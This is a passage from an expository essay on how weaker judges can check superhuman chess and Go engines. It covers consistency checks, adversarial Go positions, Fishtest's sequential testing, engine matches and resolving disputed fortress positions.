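Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) generalize this argument in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. If inputs are related in a certain way, the correct answers must also be related in a certain way. When a system's answers break that second relation, at least one is wrong. A person must be able to check both relations but doesn't need to know any of the correct answers. Software testers call this approach metamorphic testing and have used it on compilers and search engines, according to the introductory article *Metamorphic testing*.

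### Four rules for Leela

Fluri and colleagues tested Leela on four rules. The first covers the swap of sides in the example. Rotating or reflecting the board should also change nothing if there are no pawns and nobody can castle, because no other rule of chess depends on direction. If a player has only one legal move, playing it shouldn't change who stands better. Playing the engine's recommended move shouldn't change that either, because the evaluation already assumes best play.

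The last rule holds only approximately. An engine becomes more certain as the game goes on, so its evaluation can correctly change by about 1/N in a move when N half-moves remain. With 40 half-moves left, that is 0.025, and the study didn't count such small gaps as failures.

Fluri and colleagues tested three of the rules on 400,000 middlegame positions from master games, all after move 15 and with at least ten pieces on the board. The rotations and reflections required positions without pawns, which masters rarely reach, so the researchers generated 200,000 random ones in which each side had the same four pieces. They compared each of these with seven rotated or reflected versions and recorded the largest gap.

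Leela used 400 search visits for each evaluation. On its scale from −1 to +1, a gap of 0.5 is half the distance between a draw and a win. If we ignore draws, the 0.70 and 0.45 in the example become +0.40 and −0.10, a gap of 0.5.

| Rule | Gap above 0.05 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation or reflection | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
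| Forced move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Swapped sides | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0% |

Large contradictions were rare, but some were severe. The 0.03% rate for recommended moves is about 120 positions. In one position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended moving a rook to e8. After that move, Leela gave Black no chance, because White could go for checkmate.

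Leela's good result on swapped sides is probably weak evidence that it understands chess. Programs like AlphaZero represent the board from the point of view of the player to move, so the network receives almost the same input before and after the swap. If the two inputs were identical, even an untrained network would pass this check.

### Longer searches and directed searches

Leela contradicted itself less often when it searched more. With one visit, meaning no search, its evaluation changed by more than 0.5 after 3.2% of its recommended moves. This fell to 0.03% with 400 visits and below 0.01% with 3,200. Small contradictions disappeared more slowly. The share of gaps above 0.05 fell from 19.5% at 400 visits to 6.5% at 3,200, so halving it took about four times as much search.

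One chess player objected online that nobody had shown Leela to be superhuman with so few visits. The player's own copy of Leela found the winning move in both versions of one mirrored position after about 12,000 visits, or a few seconds. The researchers replied by citing *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes*, which gave a 2021 version of Leela rough human ratings of 3000 with 100 visits and 3300 with 1,000. They added that Leela contributors had told them newer versions were probably superhuman with only 20 visits. The player then agreed that a few hundred visits were almost certainly enough.

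The ratings are rough because the human and engine scales are only loosely connected, but 3000 is about 200 points above Carlsen. The contradictions therefore show errors by a superhuman player, though Leela might not make the same errors in a match, where it searches far more than 400 visits.

Random sampling becomes less effective at finding contradictions as they become rarer, so Fluri and colleagues also used a genetic algorithm. They started with 1,000 random pawnless positions and selected those where turning the board by 180 degrees changed Leela's evaluation most. They then swapped pieces between these positions, made small random changes and repeated the process for up to 20 generations. They restarted the search until they had examined 50,000 positions.

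At 1,600 visits, 0.01% of randomly sampled positions had gaps above 0.75, or about five in 50,000. Three runs of the directed search found such gaps in 0.08% to 0.2% of positions, or roughly 40 to 100 in 50,000. However, the search builds each generation of positions from the previous one, so many of these positions may be similar and share a single flaw. The directed search also found fewer small contradictions than random sampling because it was looking for large ones.

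### Stockfish at different depths

The same study tested two forms of Stockfish 15.1, one with a neural network and one with the older weighted sum. Fluri and colleagues adjusted the amount of search until each form scored about as well as Leela in matches of at least 1,000 games. The neural network form needed to search 81,000 positions per move, and the weighted-sum form needed 4.1 million.

Although the two played about equally well, the older version was more consistent. Swapping the sides changed its evaluation by more than 0.25 in 1.4% of positions, compared with 4.7% for the network version. When Fluri and colleagues cut the older version's search to 81,000 positions, its rate rose to 4.5%. This suggests that its consistency came mostly from the extra search. (Stockfish's gaps can't be compared directly with Leela's, because it reports near-certain wins much more readily.)

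Another test of Stockfish led to a dispute about what such contradictions mean. In *Metamorphic testing of chess engines*, Méndez, Benito-Parejo and colleagues (2023) tested Stockfish 15 on more than 40,000 positions and found contradictions under every rule they tried. But they limited its search to depth 10, or ten half-moves, and many of the positions were random or came from chess problems.

*Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (Martin, Khelladi and colleagues, 2025) reproduced these results, then varied the search depth and the positions. Searching deeper didn't help on the original positions, where contradictions after swapping sides became more common. But on positions from real games, most large contradictions disappeared at depth 20.

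A position from one of Carlsen's games shows how erratic the remaining contradictions can be. At depth 20, Stockfish put White 0.66 pawns ahead, a slight advantage. With the sides swapped, it put Black 2.17 pawns ahead, a decisive one. The two evaluations had roughly agreed at every depth from 12 to 19. They agreed again at 21, disagreed at 22 and 24, and agreed from 25 on. Martin and colleagues tested a sample of 200 realistic positions for up to 15 minutes each, and always found a depth after which the contradictions stopped.

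Martin and colleagues traced most of the contradictions at depth 10 to the order in which Stockfish considers moves. Swapping the sides changes that order, which at low depth affects which lines the engine searches. When they forced the same order on both versions of a position, the difference vanished in 95% of the random positions that had shown one and in 64% of those from Lichess games. At depth 20, forcing the same order completely removed the difference in only 10% of the random positions and 5% of the Lichess positions.

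Martin and colleagues call this behaviour a feature, not a bug. A patch could make the order the same in both versions, but it would slow the engine down without making it play better. That gives the developers a good reason to leave the code alone, but it doesn't make both evaluations right. Someone who stopped at depth 20 in Carlsen's position could have been badly misled by one of them.

### Irrelevant stones in Go

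In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022), Lan, Zhang and colleagues looked for contradictions in Go engines' judgments by adding one or two stones that make no difference to the game, usually inside territory that one side already controls. If placing a stone there is worth no more than passing, it shouldn't change who is winning, and the move that was best before should still be good.

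Finding these stones automatically required a strong program. Lan and colleagues used KataGo with 800 visits as an "examiner", and accepted a stone as meaningless if it changed the examiner's estimated chance of winning by no more than 0.1 compared with a pass. The same stones could have misled the examiner, so the researchers also made it consider the best move from the original board.

When the four tested Go programs ran without search, adding up to two stones misled them in 92% to 97% of games. The program then chose a move that cut its winning chances by at least 50 percentage points. A game counted as a success if the attack worked at any point in it, and an average game offered about 600,000 altered positions to try, so these percentages are not error rates per move.

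The attack still worked when KataGo used a little search. On 19 games that AlphaGo Zero, a successor of AlphaGo, had played against itself, the attack made KataGo choose a losing move in every game when KataGo used 25 visits, and in 13 games when it used 50.

Three amateur players then reviewed 100 of the altered positions. They quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90 of them, and accepted the other ten after more thought and discussion. When shown the program's original move for comparison, they recognised all the wrong moves that the networks had chosen without search, but only 70% of those chosen with search, because these mistakes were subtler. A weak judge may therefore confirm a smaller share of a system's mistakes as the system improves, even with a move for comparison.

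In the related game of NoGo, the judge was a program that had lost all 1,000 of its games against the system being tested. It could still confirm serious mistakes in half of the 20 games that Lan and colleagues examined. A judge evidently doesn't need to play well to recognise an error when it is shown the error in a simple enough position.

The attack often worked because the networks relied too heavily on the last move. Lan and colleagues partly corrected this by running the network a second time with the moves in a different order and averaging the two sets of move probabilities. Against KataGo without search, this lowered the attack's success rate from 84% to 58% with one added stone, and from 100% to 89% with up to two.

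Because Lan and colleagues edited the boards themselves, they didn't show that an opponent could steer a real game into one of these positions. Other researchers have since trained adversaries that beat KataGo in full games.

### Errors that consistency checks miss

A contradiction doesn't reveal which answer is false, but sometimes one is easier to check than the other. After Leela's rook move to e8, for instance, a fairly weak player could follow White's checkmate on the board and see that the move was a blunder.

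If the rule is wrong, a judge can also find a contradiction where there isn't one. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested language models by reflecting 500 chess positions from left to right. In 349 of them, the original position had castling rights that its reflection could not have, because reflection puts the kings on the wrong file. The legal moves and the correct evaluations could therefore differ. To limit the problem, they kept only pairs that Stockfish scored within 0.80 pawns of each other, but this made their check depend on a stronger engine again.

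A bigger problem is that an engine can make the same mistake in both versions of a position. In the ending with pawns on d2 and g7, Leela chose a drawing move over a winning one at 400, 800 and 1,600 visits. Swapping the sides would give its network almost the same input, so it would probably make the same mistake. Its choices would then be consistent, and the swapped-sides check would miss an error that the tablebase shows at once.

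Developers could also remove contradictions without removing the errors. Suppose they make the engine average its evaluations of each position and its swapped version. It will then give 0.575 for both instead of 0.70 and 0.45, and will pass the check every time. If White is winning, the original evaluations were off by 0.30 and 0.55, an average of 0.425. The new evaluations are both off by 0.425, so the average error is unchanged.

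Training a system to pass a known check could have a similar effect, and the improvement may not carry over to other checks. When Fluri and colleagues prompted the language model GPT-4 to give consistent answers about an event and its opposite, large contradictions of that kind fell from 10.9% to 2.9% of cases, but large contradictions between rewordings of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. A judge therefore learns more by checking rules that the developers have not trained the system to obey.

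## Deciding which engine is stronger by match play

A match can show which of two engines plays better without anyone having to understand the moves, because the rules determine who won. Consistency checks can't show this, since an engine that never contradicts itself can still be weak. The main difficulty with matches is that it can take tens of thousands of games to tell two strong engines apart.

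### How many games a comparison needs

Suppose an engine plays 1,000 games against a rival, winning 22%, drawing 60% and losing 18%. Its score is 0.22 + 0.30 = 0.52, which the Elo formula converts to a lead of about 14 points. Some of that may be luck. The variance of one game's result is

0.22 × (1 − 0.52)² + 0.60 × (0.5 − 0.52)² + 0.18 × (0 − 0.52)² ≈ 0.0996,

so the standard deviation is 0.316. For the average of 1,000 games it is 0.316/√1000, or about 0.010, and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that, just under 0.02. Near an even score, each 0.01 is worth about seven rating points. The lead is therefore 14 points with a margin of 14, and the tester can barely rule out that the engines are equal.

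The margin of error shrinks only with the square root of the number of games. Reducing it to two points would take about 46,000 games, and reducing it to one point would take about 185,000.

Public rating lists can also leave the order of the top engines uncertain. In the September 2026 list that Banks posted for chess with shuffled starting pieces, a newer engine called Reckless is first with a rating of 4101 and Stockfish 18 is second with 4093. Each has played about 6,000 games and has a margin of error of 8 or 9 points, so their order could easily be wrong. Leela is 21 points behind Reckless, but it has played only 463 games and its margin of error is also 21 points.

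### Testing changes to Stockfish

Stockfish's developers need more precision than this, because a typical improvement to a top engine is worth very few points. They use a public testing system called Fishtest, where anyone can propose a change to the program and volunteers' computers play the changed version against the current one.

According to Stockfish's *Creating my first test*, a new idea normally has to pass two tests. In the short one, each side gets 10 seconds for the game plus 0.1 seconds per move. The long one allows six times as much. Developers then review the code and may still reject a change that adds a lot of complexity for a small gain. The tests are sensitive enough that a 1% speedup alone has an 85% chance of passing.

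Fishtest plays each opening twice, with the colours reversed, and treats the two games as one result. The changed version can score 0, ½, 1, 1½ or 2 points from a pair. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260510-0949* (2026) records a test from May 2026 with these results:

| Points for the changed version | Pairs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| ½ | 6,871 |
| 1 | 25,032 |
| 1½ | 7,174 |
| 2 | 7 |

The totals of wins and draws imply that both games were drawn in 12,013 of the level pairs, while each version won one game in the other 13,019. In those 13,019, the opening probably mattered more than the difference between the versions. A tester who counted the games separately would treat these wins and losses as random variation and would need nearly three times as many games for the same precision.

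### When a test stops

Fishtest doesn't fix the number of games in advance. It uses a sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which compares two hypotheses and adds games until the results clearly favour one of them. In the short test, the hypotheses are that the change gains nothing (H0) and that it gains two points (H1). The running total is the log-likelihood ratio,

LLR = ln [P(results if H1 is true) / P(results if H0 is true)].

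Debian's *SPRT.cpp*, a file from the Go program Leela Zero, calculates this from separate games as

LLR = W · ln(w₁/w₀) + D · ln(d₁/d₀) + L · ln(l₁/l₀).

W, D and L are the numbers of wins, draws and losses, and the small letters are the probabilities of those results under each hypothesis. If H0 predicts 20% wins, 60% draws and 20% losses, and H1 predicts 22%, 60% and 18%, then each win adds 0.095 to the total, each loss subtracts 0.105, and a draw changes nothing. The 1,000 games in the first example would bring the total to 2.0, which means those results are about seven times as likely under H1 as under H0.

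That isn't enough for Fishtest, which passes a change at +2.94 and fails it at −2.94. The limit is ln(0.95/0.05), chosen so that a change that gains nothing has a 5% chance of passing and a change worth exactly two points has a 5% chance of failing.

Fishtest can check the total throughout the test because, if H0 is true, the likelihood ratio has at most a one-in-19 chance of ever reaching 19. An arbiter can keep checking an e-process for the same reason. A developer who stopped whenever the score looked good would have no such limit on the risk of wrongly rejecting H0, and Stockfish's guide tells developers not to stop a standard test early.

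Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* explains two refinements. First, the log-likelihood ratio (LLR) uses the five possible results of a game pair, with their probabilities estimated from the games. Second, the hypotheses are stated in "normalized Elo", which measures the lead relative to the random variation in the score, so the expected length of a test is the same whether draws are common or rare.

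A simple formula comes very close to the full calculation:

LLR ≈ N · (t₁ − t₀) · (t − (t₀ + t₁)/2).

N is the number of games, and t is the score's excess over 50% divided by the standard deviation per game. t₀ and t₁ are the values of t under the two hypotheses, and one normalized point is a t of about 1/347. In the May test, the changed version won 20,207 of 78,172 games and lost 19,894, so its score exceeded 0.5 by 0.0020. The standard deviation, after allowing for the pairs, was 0.212, so t was 0.0094, or 3.3 normalized points. With hypotheses of 0 and 2 normalized points, the formula gives an LLR of 2.95, just over the limit. The lead was 1.4 points on the ordinary Elo scale.

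Even this figure is probably too high, since a test is more likely to end in a pass just after a lucky run. Fishtest uses a separate formula to estimate gains from tests that stopped this way.

These are the hypotheses for Stockfish listed in Chess Programming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, which tests from 2026 still use:

| Test | H0 (normalized points) | H1 (normalized points) |
|---|---|---|
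| New idea, short games | 0 | 2 |
| New idea, long games | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Simplification, either length | −1.75 | 0.25 |

The standard for simplifications is lower because shorter code is worth having even if it adds no strength. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260208-1422* (2026) lists a simplification that passed its short test after 517,472 games, despite losing 304 more than it won.

The approximate formula also predicts the average number of games a test needs. With hypotheses of 0 and 2 points, a change worth either 0 or 2 points needs about 160,000 games. A change worth 1 point, midway between the hypotheses, needs about 260,000, while one worth 4 points needs about 60,000. Individual tests vary a lot, and Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260218-0454* (2026) includes one that passed after 21,424 games. Fishtest can run this many games because a short game takes one processor core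 about half a minute, according to Stockfish's *Fishtest faq*.

Requiring two passes keeps nearly all useless changes out of Stockfish, even though people try a large number of ideas. If developers tested 1,000 useless changes, about 50 would pass the short test by luck, but we should expect fewer than one to pass both. However, many real improvements also fail. A change worth one normalized point at both speeds has only about a 9% chance of passing both tests.

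Developers may combine at most two small changes that narrowly failed and retest them as one. Fishtest also compares the results from each volunteer's computer with those from the others, since a faulty machine could distort a test without anyone noticing a strange move.

### Draws and unbalanced openings

Even these methods need many more games when almost every game is a draw. In the first example, 40% of the games had a winner, and the stronger engine won 55% of those. If it still won 55% of the decisive games but only 2% of all games were decisive, its lead would fall from 14 rating points to 0.7. The random variation would also fall, but by a smaller factor, so the tester would need 20 times as many games to show which engine was stronger.

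Correspondence chess has already reached this point. Its players have days for each move and may use engines. In the 33rd world championship final, which ended in August 2025, 126 of the 136 games were draws. Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, explains that the other ten were wins only because the former champion A. S. Dronov had died during the event. Ten players shared the title. Tani (2026), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, reports that 54% of the games in the next final had finished by August 2026, all of them drawn.

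The previous champion, Jon Edwards, had won the title with only two more wins than losses. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023), he admits that one of his wins came from a clerical error. These results can't show whether the players avoided every serious mistake or made some that their opponents' engines also missed.

The engine championship TCEC avoids most draws by starting games from openings that favour one side, usually White. The engines play each opening twice, swapping colours after the first game. An engine that wins with the better side and draws with the worse one wins the pair.

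Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* lists the finals that Stockfish has won. Draws fell from 81 of the 100 games in the Season 14 final, which ended in February 2019, to 36 in the Season 29 final, which ended in April 2026. Chessdom doesn't explain why, but more unbalanced openings are probably the main cause.

Stockfish beat Reckless 59–41 in that final, with 41 wins, 23 losses and 36 draws, to take its twelfth season title in a row. If we count the games separately, its lead is 63 rating points, with a margin of error of about 55. Counting them in pairs would narrow the margin, but 100 games are too few to measure small differences. TCEC's games are too long for it to play as many as Fishtest does. According to *Season 27 superfinal statistics* (2025), the average game in that final took 4 hours and 22 minutes. At that speed, playing the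 78,172 games of the May Fishtest run one after another would take 39 years.

An opening can also be so unbalanced that White wins both games of a pair, which gives as little evidence about which engine is stronger as two draws would. Early in the Season 29 final, Norm Pollock reported in *TCEC S29 division P started* (2026) that Stockfish had won all seven of its games as White, but that Reckless had won the return game in two of the seven pairs. The most useful openings are close to the border between a win and a draw, where a slightly better engine can change the result.

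Correspondence players have also begun to try unbalanced openings. In the forum thread *ICCF tries to value draws* (2025), Harvey Williamson, who entered one such tournament, expected 99% of the games to be decisive. But if White won nearly all of them, the tournament would separate the players no better than one full of draws.

Match results also depend on more than the quality of an engine's chess. *Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025) describes a game that Leela lost on time in a drawn position, probably because of a bug. It's reasonable to count that loss when deciding which program wins matches, but it isn't evidence that Stockfish evaluated the position better.

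### AlphaZero's match with Stockfish

The conditions of a match can affect the result as much as the number of games. After AlphaZero beat Stockfish in 2017, Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, objected to the way DeepMind had set up his program.

Each side had exactly one minute per move, so Stockfish could not use the methods its developers had worked hard on for deciding when to spend extra time. It also had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already searched, which Romstad considered far too little for a search on 64 processor threads. The developers had hardly tested it with that many threads. DeepMind used Stockfish 8, which was a year old, and gave it no opening book or endgame tablebases.

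Critics also complained about the hardware. AlphaZero ran on four of Google's processors for neural networks, which Stockfish couldn't use, and AlphaZero would have been very slow on Stockfish's ordinary processors. Testers can give two such programs machines that cost the same or use the same amount of electricity, but the two choices may favour different programs.

DeepMind answered many of the objections in the full paper, published in *Science* in December 2018. The paper reported a new match of 1,000 games, with three hours per side plus 15 seconds per move. Stockfish had 32 gigabytes of memory, endgame tablebases and 44 processor cores, the same number as in the 2016 TCEC final. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. It also won matches against a newer development version of Stockfish and against a version with a strong opening book, and it still outscored Stockfish with a tenth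 of the thinking time.

The new match made it much harder to argue that AlphaZero had won only because of the settings, but its lead was smaller. The 2017 score corresponds to a lead of 100 rating points, plus or minus about 33, and the 2018 score to 52, plus or minus about 8. The poor settings may well have exaggerated the first result, but slower games also tend to produce more draws, so we can't tell from the drop how much the settings mattered.

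DeepMind never released AlphaZero, so nobody else could repeat the match. The best independent evidence comes from Leela, which uses the same design. In the forum thread *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (Uski, 2026), Uri Blass lists the scores of past finals, including Leela's wins over Stockfish by 53.5–46.5 in Season 15 and 52.5–47.5 in Season 17. Those wins support DeepMind's claim that the design could beat Stockfish. The argument about hardware has continued, and in the same thread Graham Banks uses the phrase "tying a rocket to a horse" to describe giving Leela so much graphics power.

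### What a single rating hides

A rating describes how an engine does under particular conditions. In *Stockfish vs Reckless (TCEC Season 29 Replay)*, Kovaci had several engines play fast games from the Season 29 openings on a home computer. After 276 games each, Stockfish 18 was 45 points ahead of Reckless 0.9.0. On the list for shuffled starting positions, Reckless is eight points ahead with the same versions of both engines. Both gaps could be partly luck, but the engines may also differ in how well they handle the two kinds of opening.

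Thinking time can also change which engine comes out stronger. One engine may find good moves quickly, while another gains more from a longer search. Fishtest's long test is partly meant to catch changes that help only in fast games, and developers can ask for even longer games if they think an idea needs them.

Elo ratings also assume that a single number can describe an engine's strength. If engine A scores 60% against B, and B scores 60% against C, the formula predicts that A will score 69% against C. But C might have a style that A handles badly, and score 60% against A. If the three engines play each other equally often, they will all get the same rating, and the formula will predict 50% for each pairing when the actual split is 60–40. Playing more games won't correct this error. Rankings of language models that give each model one such number have the same weakness.

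TCEC's Season 29 may be an example. Jouni Uski pointed out that Leela scored 50% against Stockfish in the division that decided the finalists, but Reckless qualified instead and lost the final to Stockfish by 18 points. An engine can qualify by beating the other engines more often, even if a rival would do better against the favourite. Blass replied that the division had too few games to draw a conclusion, but noted that Leela had scored between 41.5 and 48 points in each of its last six finals against Stockfish, while Reckless scored 41 in its final.

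A rating also can't account for opponents that the engine hasn't played, such as a weak adversary that can exploit one of its flaws.

Testing a program mostly against its own relatives can also exaggerate rating gaps. For example, a new version might correct a mistake in a kind of endgame that both versions tend to steer towards. If they reach that endgame in 10% of their games, and the new version gains half a point each time, it will score 55% and appear 35 rating points stronger. Against an unrelated engine, the same endgame might arise in only 2% of games, and the improvement would be worth about seven rating points.

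When DeepMind's researchers rated AlphaGo Zero in 2017, they included the results of earlier AlphaGo versions against the professionals Fan Hui and Lee Sedol, because ratings based only on games between the programs would have been unrealistically high.

Fishtest also measures changes by playing Stockfish against Stockfish. This finds small improvements efficiently, but the gains may be smaller against other engines. Next Chess Move plays each new development build against Stockfish 14 for 20,000 games, which measures progress without adding up the estimated gains of hundreds of separate changes. But the opponent is still an older version of Stockfish, so a rating list with many unrelated engines is a better guide to how much stronger Stockfish has become overall.

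## Settling a disagreement about a single position

A match result is an average over many positions, so it can't settle a dispute about one of them. In April 2025 Stockfish beat Leela in an online match, but in the 15th game Stockfish scored a position as an almost certain win and then failed to win in 85 more moves. To find out which engine is right about a position, analysts first have to make the two evaluations comparable. They can then give the engines more time to search, follow the engines' predicted lines, play the position out, or try to reach a position covered by a tablebase.

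### What +1.0 means

Stockfish's evaluations were once measured in pawns, but its neural network made them depend much less on material. The developers therefore changed the scale in November 2022. According to NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20221105-0815* (2022), +1.0 now means the engine has a 50% chance of winning. Nearly all the other games are draws, and a post in the forum thread *New Stockfish 15,1 evaluations* reports 49.7% wins, 50.3% draws and no losses.

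With the settings of September 2026, which appear in NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026), the probability of a win at a displayed evaluation of x is

1 / (1 + e^((1 − x)/0.199)).

Replacing x with −x gives the probability of a loss.

| Displayed evaluation | Win | Draw | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.7% | 98.7% | 0.50 |
| +0.5 | 7.5% | 92.4% | 0.54 |
| +1.0 | 50% | 50% | 0.75 |
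| +1.5 | 92.5% | 7.5% | 0.96 |
| +2.0 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.997 |

Almost the whole range from a draw to a win lies between +0.5 and +1.5 on this scale. Engine scores of +3 and +7 therefore both indicate a win, but scores of +0.5 and +1.5 differ on whether the position is a draw or a win.

The probabilities come from Stockfish's own test games and describe its results against itself at one speed and one stage of the game. In the thread *Stockfish 16 evals*, a user found that an evaluation of about +0.93 was enough for a 50% chance of winning in opening positions. The developers also adjust the scale as the engine changes. One displayed pawn equalled 377 internal units in March 2025, according to NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20250329-1054* (2025), and 304 in September 2026.

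A program has to use its own formula to display Leela's win, draw and loss probabilities in pawns, so Leela's +1.0 may not mean a 50% chance of winning. The two engines also differ in when they report a certain win. Fluri and colleagues note that Leela does so only when it has found a forced checkmate, while Stockfish does so as soon as the probability is high enough.

An analyst can convert both evaluations to expected scores, but this loses some information. A 50% chance of winning with a 50% chance of drawing gives 0.75, and so does a 75% chance of winning with a 25% chance of losing.

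*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* describes a game in which the engines' evaluations differed even on a common scale. Leela had built a fortress, a position in which the side with less material can hold a draw indefinitely. After searching 11 billion positions, Stockfish evaluated it at +7, which corresponds to an expected score of practically 1. A network of Leela's type gave the defender 2.2% wins, 76.3% draws and 21.5% losses, or an expected score of 0.60 for Stockfish. Stockfish's evaluation stayed above +3 for more than 100 moves, and the game ended in a draw.

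### Searching longer

The simplest way to settle a disagreement is to let the engine calculate for longer, and this often works. *Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) describes a game from the 2004 world championship match in which Vladimir Kramnik had prepared a line that his engine at first rated as winning. His opponent, Peter Leko, let an engine calculate for longer, which showed that Leko's own attack would end in checkmate, and he won the game.

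In the disputed position from April 2025, at least one engine did worse with more time. Uski posted the game on a computer chess forum under the title *Nice queen sacrifice from Lc0*. Stockfish, playing White against Leela, had a rook for a bishop and a pawn, and an attack on Black's king. On move 47 Stockfish moved a knight to f5, and Leela captured it with its queen. After recapturing, White was about seven pawns ahead by the usual piece values. However, white and black pawns blocked each other on five of the eight files, and Black's remaining pieces could guard the other ways in.

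An old version of Leela chose the queen sacrifice immediately and evaluated it at +0.85 for White, compared with +8.27 for the next-best reply. Eelco de Groot, another forum member, ran Promenade, a program based on Stockfish, on the position before the knight move. Promenade put White 2.60 ahead after a second and 4.24 ahead after six minutes and 775 million positions. None of its predicted lines included the sacrifice.

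A longer search has trouble with a fortress because White is still far ahead in material at the end of every line, however deep the engine looks, so the evaluation stays high. The engine will return a draw only if it searches deep enough to reach the 50-move rule or its evaluation detects the blocked position.

### Following the main line

Another forum member, Peter Martan, gave the position after the knight move to Stockfish 17.1, which also chose the queen sacrifice but still put White 3.12 ahead. In its main line (the sequence of moves it rates best for both sides), White recaptured on f5 and then just moved the queen, rooks and king around for 18 more moves, without a single capture or pawn move. A club player who could never judge the original position can see that this line isn't making progress.

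Martan then moved forward in the actual game to White's 81st move, where Stockfish's evaluation was only +1.03. When he stepped back to the position before the sacrifice, it was +1.99. Engines keep the results of earlier searches in memory, so an analyst can use results from the end of a line to improve the evaluation at its beginning.

At both 3.12 and 1.99, Stockfish's estimated chance of winning was above 99%, so the drop is less significant than it looks. Only at +1.03 was the result in real doubt, with a win and a draw about equally likely. Without converting the evaluations to probabilities, an analyst could think that stepping back had almost settled the dispute.

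Martan also tried Crystal, a version of Stockfish with added code for recognising fortresses. It chose the sacrifice within seconds. After 27 minutes and 113 billion positions, it rated White only 0.11 ahead. In an earlier run Crystal reached 0.00 in about four minutes, but Martan suspected that results left in its memory had helped.

De Groot's test of Crystal suggests that a program built to recognise fortresses doesn't necessarily find them where there are none. He moved White's king next to the blocked pawns, where the king itself could recapture the queen and get into Black's position. That change should affect the evaluation, and it did. Crystal then chose to keep the queen, and put White about 2.5 ahead after two hours.

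*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* describes a similar check on another game, in which Leela advanced a pawn to trap one of Stockfish's rooks. The paper's network gave that move a 37% probability. When the researchers removed a white pawn that the trap relied on, the probability fell to less than 5%, even though the removal gave Black a material gain. Leela won the game, and Stockfish's evaluation didn't start to favor Leela until several moves after the trap.

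### Why a line helps a weaker judge

The claim that White is winning covers an enormous number of games. White must have a move such that, whatever Black replies, White has another good move, and so on to the end. If each side has 30 legal moves at every turn, ten moves by each side allow about 3 × 10^29 different sequences, too many for anyone to check.

The judge can instead ask the engine that says White is winning to choose White's moves, and the engine that disagrees to choose Black's. If the second engine always finds Black's best defence, the judge needs to look at only one sequence of 20 moves. Each move is a smaller claim than the original one. The final position may be checkmate or simple enough to look up in a tablebase, in which case the judge can check it without trusting either engine. Proposals to have two AI advisers debate in front of a human judge rely on the same idea.

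The judge still relies on the second engine to find the best defence. If it misses the only saving move, the line will end in a genuine checkmate that proves nothing about the original position. An analyst can reduce this risk by trying other replies. Zahavy and colleagues describe a study by the grandmaster Hedinn Steingrimsson in which Leela failed to solve some fortresses after a million visits. It did better when he considered several of its top moves and guided it through the stages of the position.

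Some lines also never reach a position the judge can check. In the April game, Stockfish gave up a rook on move 83 to break through, but Black's pieces covered every square where the queen could enter. The game ended in a draw on move 132 with 17 pieces still on the board, ten too many for a complete tablebase. That is typical of a fortress, because the defender holds it by preventing the exchanges that would simplify the position.

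In such cases, a general argument can be better evidence than a long line of moves. According to The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025), people can "readily perceive" this fortress, since White's queen and rooks have no way in. A judge can check that claim square by square. The position is almost certainly a draw, though nobody has proved it.

### Playing the position out

The actual game was a fair test of the position, because the engine that predicted a White win was playing White. A single result could still be due to chance, so analysts may repeat the game with small changes to the moves or thinking time. If White wins none of 50 independent games, the true winning rate is probably below 6%.

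That rate applies only to those two players. If neither engine can find the winning plan, they will draw every game from an objectively won position. A win is more informative when the judge can review the game and find no better move for the loser.

Play-outs can also teach an engine about the position. Zahavy and colleagues had AlphaZero start half of its training games from difficult puzzles, some of them fortresses, without giving it the solutions. A quickly trained version solved 12% of their "Challenge" puzzles before this training and 76% afterwards. Starting from later stages of the puzzles and choosing moves more randomly raised this to 94%. The program had evidently missed some solutions because it kept repeating the same strong-looking moves.

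Another test used positions based on two puzzles by the physicist Roger Penrose, along with other blocked positions. AlphaZero judged 88% of positions correctly when the researchers chose at random which ones to hold back from training, but only 12% when they held back every variation on one Penrose puzzle. Playing a position out can therefore correct an engine's judgement of that position and its close relatives without making the engine reliable on other fortresses.

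### Engines that learned from the same games

Most strong engines are not independent of one another, which limits the value of a third engine as a tiebreaker. Leela Chess Zero's *The importance of open data* (2021) announced that Stockfish had begun using a network trained on Leela's data. When Stockfish's developers released version 14, they named the collaboration with Leela as one of two major steps behind its more accurate evaluations. A post in the programmers' thread *NNUE training set generation* describes the training data as nearly raw Leela data plus some games that Stockfish had played against itself.

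Other engines use the same source. The published training files of the engine Stoofvlees, *stoofvlees data*, include seven months of Leela data from 2024 for experiments with mixtures. Some programmers avoid this. *Zevra Self-Play Training Data* states that the Zevra engine learned only from its own games. *Beyond Stockfish and Leela*, a set of slides by Killer Chess Training, recommends engines with original data to players looking for new opening ideas.

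Suppose two engines each misjudge 10% of hard positions, calling a draw a win or the reverse. If their errors are independent, they are both wrong 1% of the time and both right 81% of the time, so when they agree, the chance that they are wrong is 1.2%. Now suppose that shared training data mislead both engines in 5% of positions, and that their other errors are independent. The chance that they are wrong when they agree rises to 5.8%, so the second engine's agreement cuts the judge's risk of error by less than half compared with relying on one engine.

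The training data doesn't show the real figure, but a tester could estimate it from solved positions. In the four-piece endings that Sadmine and colleagues used, Stockfish and Leela would both have erred in about 1,290 of the 9.9 million positions if their mistakes without search had been independent. A much larger overlap would suggest shared errors, although it could also arise because some positions are hard for every engine. Comparing it with the overlap between Leela and an unrelated engine such as Zevra would help separate the two causes.

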